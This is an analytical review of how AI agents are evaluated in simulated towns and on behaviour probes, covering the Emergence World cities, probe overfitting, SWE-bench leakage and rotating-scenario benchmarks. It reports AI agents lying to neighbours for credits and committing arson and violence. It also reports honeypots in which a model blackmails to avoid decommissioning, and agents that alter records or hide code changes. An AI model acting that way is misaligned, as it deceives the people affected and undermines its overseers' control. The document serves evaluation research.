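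The classifier flagged nothing in the Claude city for the first nine days. This is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's conclusions, that a city's course is more or less settled within a week. That conclusion may hold for crime, but anyone who had stopped the Claude city after a week would have seen no sign of the deceptions.

The count of 18 confirmed deceptions also overstates the number of separate incidents, because the classifier counts a false claim once for each agent who receives it. All 29 flags in the Claude city come from about six episodes. Two of those were experiments in which agents deliberately spread a false claim to see how others would respond, which leaves roughly four episodes to account for the 18.

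The highest count of deceptions also doesn't mean the highest rate. The Grok city's 183 crimes were 4.6% of its actions, which implies about 4,000 actions in total, so its four confirmed deceptions come to about one per thousand actions. If Kade was typical of the Claude city, that city saw about 18,000 actions, and its 18 deceptions come to about the same rate. On this rough estimate, Claude's agents may have told more lies simply because they lived longer.

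The existence proof still holds. A model can avoid every forbidden tool for 15 days and still cheat its neighbours out of credits, and a crime count alone would not have revealed the cheating.

### Where the automatic flags went wrong

The check against the records is the most useful part of the study for anyone who plans to score a long run automatically.

| City | Flags for deception | Confirmed | Wrong | Impossible to check | Declared experiments |
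|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Outside the Claude city, only 21 of 52 flags were confirmed. The ranking is also uncertain because nobody could check some of the flags. If all nine unchecked flags in the mixed city were real, it would have 21 deceptions and the Claude city would no longer rank first.

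A Gemini agent correctly complained that Anvil, the engineer, had stolen five credits and set a fire, but the classifier flagged the complaint as a fabrication. An evaluator who relied on the raw flags would be penalising agents for reporting crimes. The classifier also wrongly flagged offers to buy votes as lies, which accounts for all four flags against Claude agents in the mixed city.

It also tended to count talk of an act as the act itself. Across all its categories, it reported 414 violations in the Grok city, where the crime count was 183, and 23 in the GPT-5-mini city, where the crime count was 2. Part of the excess came from failed attempts and from agents writing about things they had already done. Akkil and colleagues found a similar gap between corrupt offers and completed deals, so whether Grok's city was corrupt depends on which of the two is counted. Agents there made about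 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, but across all five cities only two vote trades and no bribes went through.

Checking the flagged actions can't reveal violations the classifier missed. The classifier received at most 300 characters of detail for each action, and the nine times a batch of 50 actions failed to process, the software recorded all 50 as innocent. The classifier was a Gemini model, so it may have judged the Gemini city more leniently. The only test for missed cases covered violations committed with the three crime tools, which are the easiest to spot.

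A better test would be to read a random sample of the actions the classifier passed, though the sample would have to be large. By the formula for clean runs, finding no deception in 300 sampled actions would still be compatible with a deception rate of 1%, or about 180 missed deceptions in a city with 18,000 actions.

The human checkers' results also had problems. They report 12 confirmed deceptions in the mixed city, but they attribute 10 to Gemini agents and say three flags against Grok agents were also confirmed, which makes 13. They also list a claim about Lux, the newcomer who never arrived, as misinformation about a nonexistent agent. But the town hall's records marked the proposal to create Lux as implemented, so the agent who made the claim may have believed those records.

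### How much the prompts supplied

OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, calls the arson, theft and violence "emergent harmful behaviors". "Emergent" suggests that nobody built these behaviours in. At least for the violence, that is hard to reconcile with the prompts, which Akkil and colleagues reprint.

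Anchor's job description begins with an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and recommends physical confrontations as one way to do so. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, has instructions to take what it can. Every agent also has a need called influence, which runs down over time. The prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore it, then immediately warns that physical violence is criminal. The description of the arson tool reserves it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

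In the logs, agents pick up these cues. In the Grok city's first fight, Blackbox punched Anchor, whose job description calls complacency the enemy, and Anchor hit back with a remark about punching the complacency out.

The same goes for the admirable behaviour. Flora was prompted to pursue taxes and an economy that punishes inaction, and it proposed a tax on inaction on the first day in the Claude city. Lovely, who built the monument, was instructed to be the city's memory. Genome was prompted to run social experiments with real hypotheses, so it is less surprising that agents in these cities ran experiments on one another.

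Still, ten Claude agents read the same lines about punching and never punched anyone. The prompts supplied the idea and a motive, and the models differed in whether they acted on them. The finding is sound, but it is about how models respond to a provocation that the designers wrote. The designers also anticipated the violence, since they included the three crime tools to create moral dilemmas and counted how often agents used them. Deleting a few lines from the prompts and running the cities again would show how much of the violence the wording caused.

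The deceptions are more plausibly unprompted, because no agent's job description includes lying about its balance. The energy rule provides a motive, since an agent without credits will eventually die, but an agent could also have begged honestly or spent the credits it had.

It isn't clear that the lies were against the rules. Akkil and colleagues state that every agent received explicit prohibitions on deception and on hoarding. Yet neither ban appears in the prompt they reprint or in the five articles of the starting constitution, and they define the tenth indicator as covering acts that break no explicit prohibition. So the Claude agents may have lied without breaking any rule they could see. If so, the zero crimes and the 18 deceptions are less contradictory than they appear, and a Claude city with a clear rule against lying might have had fewer lies.

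### Critics, replies and a second season

Several independent writers distrusted the results for related reasons. alphai.cz (2026) is sceptical because so much depends on how the developers build the world and which tools they provide. The newsletter AI Governance Lead calls the experiment a genuine advance in long multi-agent testing, but criticises its engineered incentives, small population, chance variation and lack of an outside audit. Gizmodo's *Researchers put AI models in charge of a simulated society* complained that the experiment didn't seem to define a crime, but the paper does define one.

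A deeper objection is reamby's argument, in *The World that deleted itself*, that the measures treat constitutions and votes as the marks of a working society. A society that ran on informal trust would score badly however well it worked. The scorecard is a little subtler than that. Akkil and colleagues regard 55–85% of votes in favour as healthy and anything higher as rubber-stamping, so the Claude city loses marks for agreeing too much.

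But the 98% figure behind the rubber-stamping verdict could be partly a product of the voting rule. A proposal passes automatically with the seventh vote in favour, and the proposer's own vote is implicit, so it needs six more. The Claude city cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, an average of 5.7 each. This suggests that voting stops when a proposal passes, in which case up to three opponents per proposal may never have voted.

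Pajiba's *In an AI simulation cage match can there be a winner* mentions that a member of the developers' team joined a discussion of the experiment on Reddit. The developers' fullest answer to the critics is the paper's list of limitations, where Akkil and colleagues decline to rank the models or make causal claims about them. Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive and a co-author of the paper, has been less cautious in public, telling Verdict that no amount of model-level guardrails will keep such systems from becoming unpredictable over time. One published run per city, on four mostly cheap models, can't support such a general claim.

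A second season began on 29 June 2026. In JDN's *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026), an interview from a week later, Nitta says that the characters and roles are unchanged and that Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models have joined. The interview was too early to include results. Keeping the characters and roles makes the seasons easier to compare, but the company has also introduced planned shocks, so a difference between the seasons could come from either the shocks or the models.

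### The price of a fixed start and of a fixed score

The fixed start was worthwhile because the gap between no crimes and 683 can't be due to one city having started richer or with an old quarrel. The AI Village offers no comparison as clean. But the fixed start also limited variety, since all five cities contained the same ten characters. One of them, Anchor, had instructions to pick fights, so running the cities again from the same start mostly shows how models behave around Anchor. Further runs would also repeat any flaw in the set-up, such as the missing rule about lying. After a few runs of each city, an evaluator would probably learn more from a second cast of characters than from more runs with the first.

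Fixing the score does less harm, provided that evaluators keep the logs for later rescoring. The prompts don't mention the eleven indicators, so the scoring had little chance to distort what the agents did. A fixed score also lets evaluators compare next year's models with this year's on the same measure. For deception, this requires keeping the classifier and the checking procedure fixed as well, because a change of judge could be mistaken for a change in the models' honesty. The main danger is that evaluators look no further than the first score, which in the Claude city was zero.

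Emergence World is therefore evidence against extending the argument about fixed probes to standardisation in general. Although the map, cast, rules, tools and opening balances were fixed, the cities developed differently and produced behaviour that one of the company's scores didn't capture. The study had no probes, so it can't show whether probes do the harm critics expect.

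## Overfitting to fixed probes

Developers can train for the exam town, unlike Emergence World, because the merchant's letter reaches the treasurer in every run. Premise 1 of the argument against standardising is that models overfit to such probes. Whether they do depends on what counts as overfitting, since a model can do worse on new probes for several other reasons.

Suppose an evaluator has a recipe for probe letters in which a stranger offers the treasurer a profitable deal and asks to skip the vote. The evaluator writes 100 of these letters and uses the same 100 to test every model. A model's fixed failure rate is the share of those 100 letters that get the treasurer to pay. Its fresh failure rate is the share that would do so among all the letters the recipe could produce. The model has overfitted if its fixed rate is lower than its fresh rate because someone used the 100 letters,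 knowledge of them, or scores on them to make or choose the model.

This is close to what Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, call adaptive overfitting, meaning overfitting that comes from reusing a test set. They measure it as

adaptivity gap = L_D(f) − L_S(f)

L_S(f) is the error of model f on the test set S, and L_D(f) is its error over the whole distribution D that S came from. If f doesn't depend on S, the two errors should differ only by chance.

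In practice, the "because" in the definition is the hardest part to establish, since an evaluator can measure two failure rates but can't tell from them alone why they differ.

### Four routes to a good score

A model can come to do well on known probes in at least four ways, only one of which requires the probe itself to leak.

| Route | What the developer needs | Must the probe be public? |
|---|---|---|
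| Leaked probe: the probe enters the training data | The probe's text | Yes, unless it leaks privately |
| Look-alike training: the developer trains on situations of the same shape | A rough idea of the probe | No |
| Picking the winner: the developer chooses between versions by their probe results | The scores | No |
| Familiar co-players: the developer tunes an agent to a fixed set of neighbours | Access to those neighbours | No |

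Probes can leak through logs as well as through published test sets. Kapoor and colleagues ask evaluators to publish their logs. This is good advice for most purposes, but publishing the exam town's log would reveal the merchant's letter word for word. An evaluator who runs a model on its developer's servers also sends the developer every probe, whether or not the developer uses them.

Training on look-alikes requires much less information about the probe. The description "A merchant tempts the treasurer to skip a vote" would be enough to generate thousands of similar letters, and a developer worried about embezzlement might write them without having heard of the town. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which describes a large suite of language-model tests called HELM, counts a model as contaminated if it has been exposed to either the specific test items or others from the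 same distribution. It adds that the second kind of exposure may be entirely intentional.

Choosing the version with the best test score can inflate the reported score even if the developer never sees a letter. Suppose a developer makes ten versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 10%, and tests them all on the same 100 letters. If their results are independent, the best version will fail on only 5.7 letters on average. The developer releases that version and reports its score, but it will fail on about 10 in 100 fresh letters, like the others. Real versions of one model tend to fail on the same letters, which would make the effect smaller.

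*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, let a small group of companies test several versions privately and submit only the one they preferred. In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real site also showed gains, even from submitting the same model more than once.

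Overfitting to familiar co-players can happen only in worlds with several agents. In the exam town, the treasurer's nine neighbours run on the same third model throughout. A developer with access to that model could train its treasurer among the same nine characters for thousands of runs. The treasurer might learn that one neighbour always checks the accounts, and stay honest only while that neighbour is around. Testing it with unfamiliar neighbours would expose this.

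This route doesn't involve a probe, so it also applies to the common-start town. For instance, Emergence World has kept its ten characters for its second season, and the company had already published their job descriptions.

### Precise enough to optimise for

The best argument for premise 1 is Kapoor and colleagues' point that a task precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for. Benchmark tasks must be precisely specified and automatically checkable, and so must tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and software rewards the attempts that score well.

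The merchant's letter fits this description. Software can restart the town on day 12, deliver a letter, and check whether more than 20 coins left the treasury without six votes. These steps also supply most of what a training exercise needs. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some evaluation platforms, such as Harbor, already double as training platforms. They add that keeping a test set secret may not help much if developers can train on very similar public tasks.

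This convincingly explains how scores rise, but it doesn't establish that the improvement is false. If practising on merchants made the treasurer honest with everyone, the improvement would be real. Premise 1 depends on how far the improvement carries over beyond the probes, which is a question for experiments.

### Training Claude on look-alike honeypots

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiments, which were run at Anthropic to reduce failures on three honeypots, probes that tempt a model into misconduct. In one, a model that handles email learns that it is about to be decommissioned and that the man responsible is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Another tempts the model to sabotage research, and the third tempts it to frame someone for a crime.

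The researchers first used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios structured like the test, in which the assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant refused to act unethically.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Average failure rate on the three honeypots |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
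| Look-alikes in which the assistant resists | 15% |
| Look-alikes in which it also reasons about ethics | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |

The look-alike training did not reduce misconduct on a held-out automated audit, which covers a broader range of bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, also reports this result. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

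A dataset that looked much less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, improved the honeypot results as much as the largest set of look-alikes had, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The model trained on it also did better on an older version of the audit. So a low failure rate on a fixed probe can reflect a real improvement, depending on how the developer achieved it.

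Leaked probes can't explain these results, because Sonnet 4 had finished its initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. The experiments therefore isolate the effect of look-alike training fairly well.

They also show why the phrase "probes of the same kind" matters. The researchers trained on newly generated scenarios, not on the three honeypots themselves, so the honeypots were in effect fresh probes of the same kind. The improvement carried over to them, from 22% to about 3%, but not to the broader audit. Sonnet 4 had overfitted to a type of probe rather than to particular probes. In the town, even a new batch of merchants' letters might therefore not expose a treasurer who still pays forged invoices.

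The experiments give less support to the idea that any precise test is easy to beat. Training on ten thousand examples of correct behaviour in near-copies of the test removed only about a third of the failures. The larger reductions came after the researchers improved the reasoning in the examples.

Anthropic also used look-alike training on two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training and scored zero on the same test. Little can be inferred about the cause, because Opus 4.5 differs from Sonnet 4.5 in many other ways. Still, two models with practically the same score on a fixed probe behaved quite differently elsewhere.

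According to Anthropic's shorter account, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test. Haiku 4.5's score is weaker evidence of good behaviour than Opus 4.5's, because only Haiku was trained on similar tests, which a reader can't tell from the scores alone.

In later work, Anthropic looked for new failures across a broad range of simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. These cases show that an agent can do well on the blackmail test and still misbehave in other ways. They can't show how much misconduct the test misses, because the researchers searched for failures instead of sampling situations at random.

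### Coding problems that models had already seen

The best-documented case of leaked probes is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems that OpenAI curated in 2024. Each problem comes from a bug in one of 12 open-source projects, and a model passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests. The bugs and the human programmers' fixes were already public online.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked for leaks. It gave GPT-5 the details of each problem and up to 15 turns to get three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to reproduce memorised material. One judge model graded how much each revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or word-for-word details of the problem. Gemini could recite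 details of both the problem and the fix when given only the problem's identification number.

The audit also found that many of the tests were unfair. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and at least 59.4% had serious flaws. For example, some tests required a specific function name that the problem never mentioned. A model that remembers the original fix can pass such a test, while an equally good programmer who has never seen it will fail.

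Those flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the full set. If a model can solve them only through memory or luck, its score without either should top out at around 84%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, so most further gains would have had to come from the problems where memory helps most.

OpenAI's audit provides evidence that models had seen benchmark problems, and OpenAI says this makes models more likely to solve them, but it doesn't estimate how many points this added to any model's score. Flaws in the tests complicate matters, because they can make scores as misleading as overfitting can. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", and OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended, are broken.

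*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) deliberately trained small, older language models on nine of the ten tests in a short version of HELM, then evaluated them on all ten. Versions of one model, T5, scored well on the tests they had seen and much worse on the one they hadn't. The experiment's design made this result largely expected, and the held-out test was a different task, not a fresh set of similar items. Still, the result gives some idea of how much heavy exposure to a test's answers can inflate a model's score.

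A behaviour probe would leak slightly differently from a coding problem, which a model can pass from memory only if it remembers several lines of code. To pass the merchant's letter, the model only has to associate merchants with refusing, which it could learn from a single blog post about the town.

### ImageNet and Kaggle

Machine-learning researchers worried about overfitting long before language-model agents existed, but when they tested for it in 2019, they found much less than they expected.

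*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) examined ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures whose test images researchers had competed on for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran a decade's worth of models on them.

Accuracy on the new test sets was 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10. The order of the models hardly changed, which suggests that overfitting was not the main cause. The top model on the old ImageNet test fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and came third on the new one. AlexNet, a much older model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place.

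Newer models had had more chances to adapt to the old images, so if overfitting had caused the drop, their advantage over older models should have shrunk on the new images. Instead, it grew, with each additional point of accuracy on the old test corresponding to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Recht and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out overfitting that lowered every model's score by the same amount.

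Their preferred explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. They had asked paid workers to pick out the images that matched each label, then made three test sets that differed in how often workers had picked the images. All three contained correctly labelled images from the same source. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test for the set of images that workers picked most often, and 11.8 points lower for the set meant to match the original.

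The matching itself was less accurate than it seemed. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) remeasured how often workers picked each image and corrected for statistical bias in the matching. This left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the initial 11.7-point accuracy drop unexplained.

Roelofs and colleagues avoided the problem of matching by studying 120 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Kaggle splits each test set into a public half and a private half, normally at random. Contestants see their scores on the public half throughout the contest, but Kaggle uses the private half to pick the winner. The two halves should be equally hard, so lower scores on the private half would suggest overfitting.

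Roelofs and colleagues found little sign of overfitting, even in contests with up to 35,000 submissions. Among the best entries, any overfitting typically lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The exceptions mostly had a split that wasn't properly random or a very small test set. One contest scored its entrants publicly on only 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 examples from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 examples to protect against overfitting.

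### Why behaviour probes are easier to overfit

These results are good evidence that repeated testing need not ruin a test. They carry over poorly to agent worlds, though, for three reasons.

The most obvious weakness is the small number of probes. Even 100 letters are far fewer than 10,000, and the exam town delivers only five probes in 30 days. An evaluator could collect more responses by running the town many times, but even a thousand responses would cover only those five probes. The contest with seven people had the same weakness.

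Behaviour probes are also easy to imitate. The treasurer can pass every version of the merchant's letter by following one rule, "never pay a stranger without a vote", whereas no single rule will identify the contents of 10,000 photographs. Kaggle contestants mostly learned about the public half from their scores, and their models had to learn the task from separate training data. A language-model developer can generate as many similar temptations as its budget allows, along with the desired responses.

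Finally, developers differ in how much they train their models on tasks that resemble the test, so rankings may not hold up as they did on ImageNet. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found this problem in language models even without leaked questions. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, newer models appeared to be more accurate than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. The advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how much the models had trained on that type of task. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 are a smaller example of this problem, since the blackmail test ranks them about equal but the broader evidence does not.

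However, a developer has strong commercial reasons to do well on a famous coding benchmark and hardly any to do well in an obscure simulated town. If an evaluator runs the town once per model and nobody trains on anything similar, there is little opportunity to overfit. Premise 1 is therefore too strong as a general claim about models, but it is a reasonable default for well-known types of temptation, such as blackmail, for which developers have already built training data.

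### Two failures against fifteen

Suppose the evaluator suspects overfitting and writes 100 fresh letters. The treasurer fails 2 of the 100 fixed letters and 15 of the 100 fresh ones. The gap is 13 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98/100 + 0.15 × 0.85/100) ≈ 0.075

or about 7.5 points either way. The true gap is therefore probably between 5.5 and 20.5 points, and chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

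That calculation assumes the 200 letters are independent. If the evaluator made each set by rewording a few templates, the treasurer will tend to pass or fail all the versions of a template together. If 100 such letters give only as much information as 25 independent ones, the margin doubles to 15 points, and the gap could be due to chance.

Even a real gap needn't be overfitting. Recht and colleagues divide the difference between an old and a new test into three parts, which for failure rates look like this:

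fresh − fixed = adaptivity gap + difference in difficulty + luck in the fresh sample

Imagine that the treasurer would fail 6% of all letters like the original ones. The fresh letters have a different author, who happens to write more tempting offers, and the treasurer would fail 13% of all letters like those. The 13 points then break down as

15 − 2 = (6 − 2) + (13 − 6) + (15 − 13) = 4 + 7 + 2

Only the 4 points could be due to overfitting, and even those might be due to chance. A model with a true failure rate of 6% and no previous exposure to the fixed letters would fail two or fewer of them about 6% of the time.

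In a town, difficulty depends on more than the letter. When a fresh letter arrives on day 25, the treasury may be nearly empty and the treasurer's memory full of earlier bargains. If the evaluator has changed the model that judges the responses, the new judge may be stricter. The treasurer may also have behaved better on the old letters because it recognised them as a test, which is a different problem from overfitting.

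Picking the best-scoring version is easier to rule out as the whole explanation. If each version of the model had a true failure rate of 15%, a given version would fail two or fewer fixed letters about once in 66,000 attempts. If the true rate were 10%, and the fresh result were partly bad luck, there would be about a 2% chance that at least one of ten independent versions would do that well.

The evaluator can estimate the difference in difficulty by testing more than one model, as Recht and colleagues did. Suppose an older model, which finished training before anyone wrote the fixed letters and had no practice on anything similar, fails 10 of them and 16 of the fresh ones. Its gap of 6 points can't be due to overfitting, so the fresh letters are probably harder. Subtracting those 6 points from the treasurer's gap of 13 leaves 7 that overfitting might explain.

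The subtraction also combines the uncertainty of four failure rates. The 7-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the evaluator still can't tell whether the treasurer overfitted. With the same failure rates, the evaluator would need roughly 300 independent letters in each set to bring the margin down to 7 points.

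## Rotating, held-out and generated scenarios

An evaluator who needs 300 fresh letters to find out whether the old ones still work may see little reason to keep the old ones. One reply to the argument against standardising is to keep the question fixed and change the scenario. For the treasurer, the question would always be whether it pays out shared money without a vote when someone offers a profit. The person making the offer could be a merchant this year and a cousin with a fishing boat the next.

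According to Anthropic, evaluations can go out of date because they end up in the training data of new models or because models improve until the tests no longer measure what their makers wanted to know. Evaluators can respond in several different ways, all of which could loosely be called "fresh scenarios".

Evaluators can hold a scenario out by keeping it from developers until the evaluation runs. This works best the first time, because running the scenario on the developer's servers reveals it to the developer. Evaluators can also replace each scenario after use, but then they have to keep writing new ones. Or they can write a template and have software fill it in. For example, a template for letters to a treasurer, with ten strangers, ten offers and ten excuses for skipping the vote, produces 1,000 letters, but an agent playing the treasurer can pass every one with a single simple rule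 about strangers.

Evaluators can also add scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 to the library of a tool in which one model audits another through simulated conversations. New scenarios broaden the test, but any advantage a model has from having seen the old ones still raises its average score as long as those scenarios are counted.

### New neighbours in Melting Pot

An easy way to make a new scenario in a world with several agents is to change the other agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a test suite built on this idea. The agents it tested were small neural networks that learned simple video games by trial and reward, not language models.

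The researchers first build a game world with a map, objects and rules, which they call a substrate. Developers may train their agents in it for as long as they like. Separately, the researchers train bots with particular habits and check that the bots behave as intended over 10 to 30 games. They then put some of a developer's agents into the world with some of the bots, allow no further learning, and record the average reward of the developer's agents.

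In one world, Clean Up, players earn rewards by picking berries, but the berries stop growing if nobody cleans the river. One of the bots cleans only when others do. An agent that has only played with dedicated cleaners might never have learned to start cleaning on its own, and testing it with this bot would reveal that.

Melting Pot had 21 worlds and about 85 scenarios. The developer's agents outnumbered the bots in some scenarios and were outnumbered in others. In still others, copies of a single agent filled every place, to show what would happen if everybody behaved like that agent.

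Several agents did well in training and badly in the tests. In two of the games, agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward did about as well in training as selfish agents, but scored closer to random play when tested with the bots. They had learned to cooperate in groups where everyone else cooperated, so bots that didn't cooperate could exploit them. Leibo and colleagues call this overfitting, in this case to familiar co-players.

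The whole suite is public, so only a rule keeps these scenarios out of training. The researchers deliberately broke this rule to estimate the best possible scores, training "exploiter" agents directly on individual test scenarios. These agents often, but not always, scored highest. It would be hard to tell from the scores whether a developer had secretly done the same.

### The Concordia contest

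*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that applied the same approach to language-model agents, this time with scenarios the entrants could not see in advance.

The contest took place in late 2024 and used five text-based worlds. Friends chose a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played games of trust. In each world, a language model acted as game master and decided the outcome of each action an agent attempted.

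For two months, entrants could submit an agent once a day and get a score on public scenarios. The organisers then ran the final entries on 14 held-out scenarios, which used the same five worlds but changed the time, place, number of players and co-players. These scenarios still tested, roughly, whether an agent could find deals that benefit everyone.

Every agent ran on Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters, and entrants supplied only the harness. This was fair to teams with little money, but the contest therefore compared harnesses and provided almost no evidence of how models compare.

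The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible result in each scenario to 1 for the best. Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent".

Several entrants reported that their agents had scored markedly higher on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues say this may indicate overfitting. It may, but the held-out scenarios were probably harder too, because the organisers had included some co-players who were not inclined to cooperate, whereas the public scenarios had only cooperative ones. No entrant had tuned the baseline agent, so if its score also fell, harder scenarios would account for part of the drop in the entrants' scores.

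The five highest-ranked entries and the baseline then played one another. The entry that had been fourth won, and the entry that had been first came last, behind the baseline, which had originally ranked 16th. The first and fourth entries had been close in the original ranking, only 24 points apart in Elo, a rating system from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the higher-rated agent would be expected to win about 53% of the time. Other ways of combining the same results had put the eventual winner anywhere from second to thirteenth. After the final, the winner was rated 128 points above the entry that had been first, which gives it an expected win rate of about 68% against that entry.

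So the change of neighbours probably mattered, though the results were also quite noisy. An evaluator who tests a treasurer among only one set of townspeople should be cautious about calling it the best.

### Alem and its 13 models

Human designers wrote the contest's scenarios in advance. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) presents Alem, a benchmark that uses software to generate its scenarios. Alem puts a warrior, a forager and a miner in a survival game with nine levels, where they explore, trade, build and fight.

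At the start of each episode, the software creates a new map and marks some of its trees, ores, building sites and monsters as needing cooperation. It randomly sets how many agents each one needs and whether they must act at the same time or one after another within a short window. At every step, each agent gets a text description of its surroundings, its teammates' messages, its own notes and its last eight observations and actions, and replies with one action.

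A single number, α, sets the difficulty. Raising it from 0.3 (Easy) to 0.9 (Hard) keeps the map the same but shortens the window for a handover from 9–17 steps to 3–6. It also cuts an agent's chance of success at a job outside its speciality from 70% to 10%.

Tessera and colleagues tested 13 models, the strongest of them from early 2026, in teams of three copies. The scores are percentages of the maximum reward, with separate figures for ordinary progress and for coordination. These are some of the results on Hard:

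| Team | Ordinary progress | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Average of the 13 models | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| Agents trained in Alem for 100 million steps | 12.2% | 5.6% |
| Agents trained in Alem for 1 billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% |
| Three of the researchers, one session | 24.4% | 18.9% |

GPT-5.4 was nearly as good as Gemini at surviving and building, but much worse at coordinating. Each model played only ten episodes on Hard, yet the gap in coordination is well outside the margins of error. Generated scenarios can therefore distinguish between models, at least when the difference is this large.

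There is also some evidence that the models weren't drawing on memory. Alem builds on Craftax, an older public game whose rules a model might know from training, but knowing those rules hardly helped with the new tasks. On Hard, one Gemma model scored 0.7% for coordination when it was given the full Craftax rules without Alem's own coordination rules and cues, compared with 8.8% when it had both.

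But generating new scenarios does not stop a developer from training for a template, and Alem's code is public. The trained agents, which were not language models, practised in worlds made by the same generator. With ten times as much practice, their best coordination score rose from 5.6% to 17.6%, although they could not have memorised the particular maps. This isn't overfitting as defined here, because the improvement carried over to fresh scenarios of the same kind.

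The difficulty setting had little effect on the language models' average total score, which was about 6% on Easy, Medium and Hard. Gemma 4 26B scored higher on Hard (7.4%) than on Easy (5.6%). Tessera and colleagues suggest that most models coordinate too unreliably for the setting to matter. So when an evaluator rotates scenarios, a generator's difficulty labels may not match how hard the scenarios are for a given model.

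Coordination also depended on which models played together. The researchers tested six teams of mixed models, and all six coordinated worse than the average of the same models playing with copies of themselves. In one team of Gemini and two Gemma models, swapping the roles changed the coordination score from 5.0% to 8.6%.

### Bloom and what others need to repeat a run

Alem's tasks have rules that software can check, such as whether two agents struck the same tree at the same moment. Many questions about behaviour don't. *Bloom*, which Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) released at Anthropic, starts from a description in ordinary language, for example "the treasurer pays out shared money without the required vote". It then works in four stages:

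1. A model expands the description, and any example transcripts, into a fuller account of the behaviour and how it might arise.
2. A model writes scenarios meant to bring the behaviour out, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the model under test.
3. A model acts out each scenario with the model under test, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools.
4. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and another model summarises the whole set.

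Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, including flattering a user's delusions and resisting shutdown. For each model and behaviour, they generated three sets of 100 scenarios and reported the share of transcripts that scored 7 or more. Each scenario was an exchange of at most 15 turns with one model, not a run of a simulated world. An evaluator could use Bloom to write letters for the treasurer, but would still need a separate simulation of the town.

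The description and all the settings go into a configuration file called a seed. Gupta and colleagues ask people to cite the seed with every result, because in their experiments, changing the model that acts out the scenarios sometimes changed the results a lot. For example, a model instructed to become steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation scored only about one point higher than an ordinary one when GPT-5 acted out the scenarios, but about six points higher when other models did.

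Rankings can also shift. Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly four Claude models favoured their own work when judging, and repeated the test with the evaluating model set to different levels of reasoning. Agreement between the rankings was 0.38, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings every time). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased almost every time, while the other three changed places.

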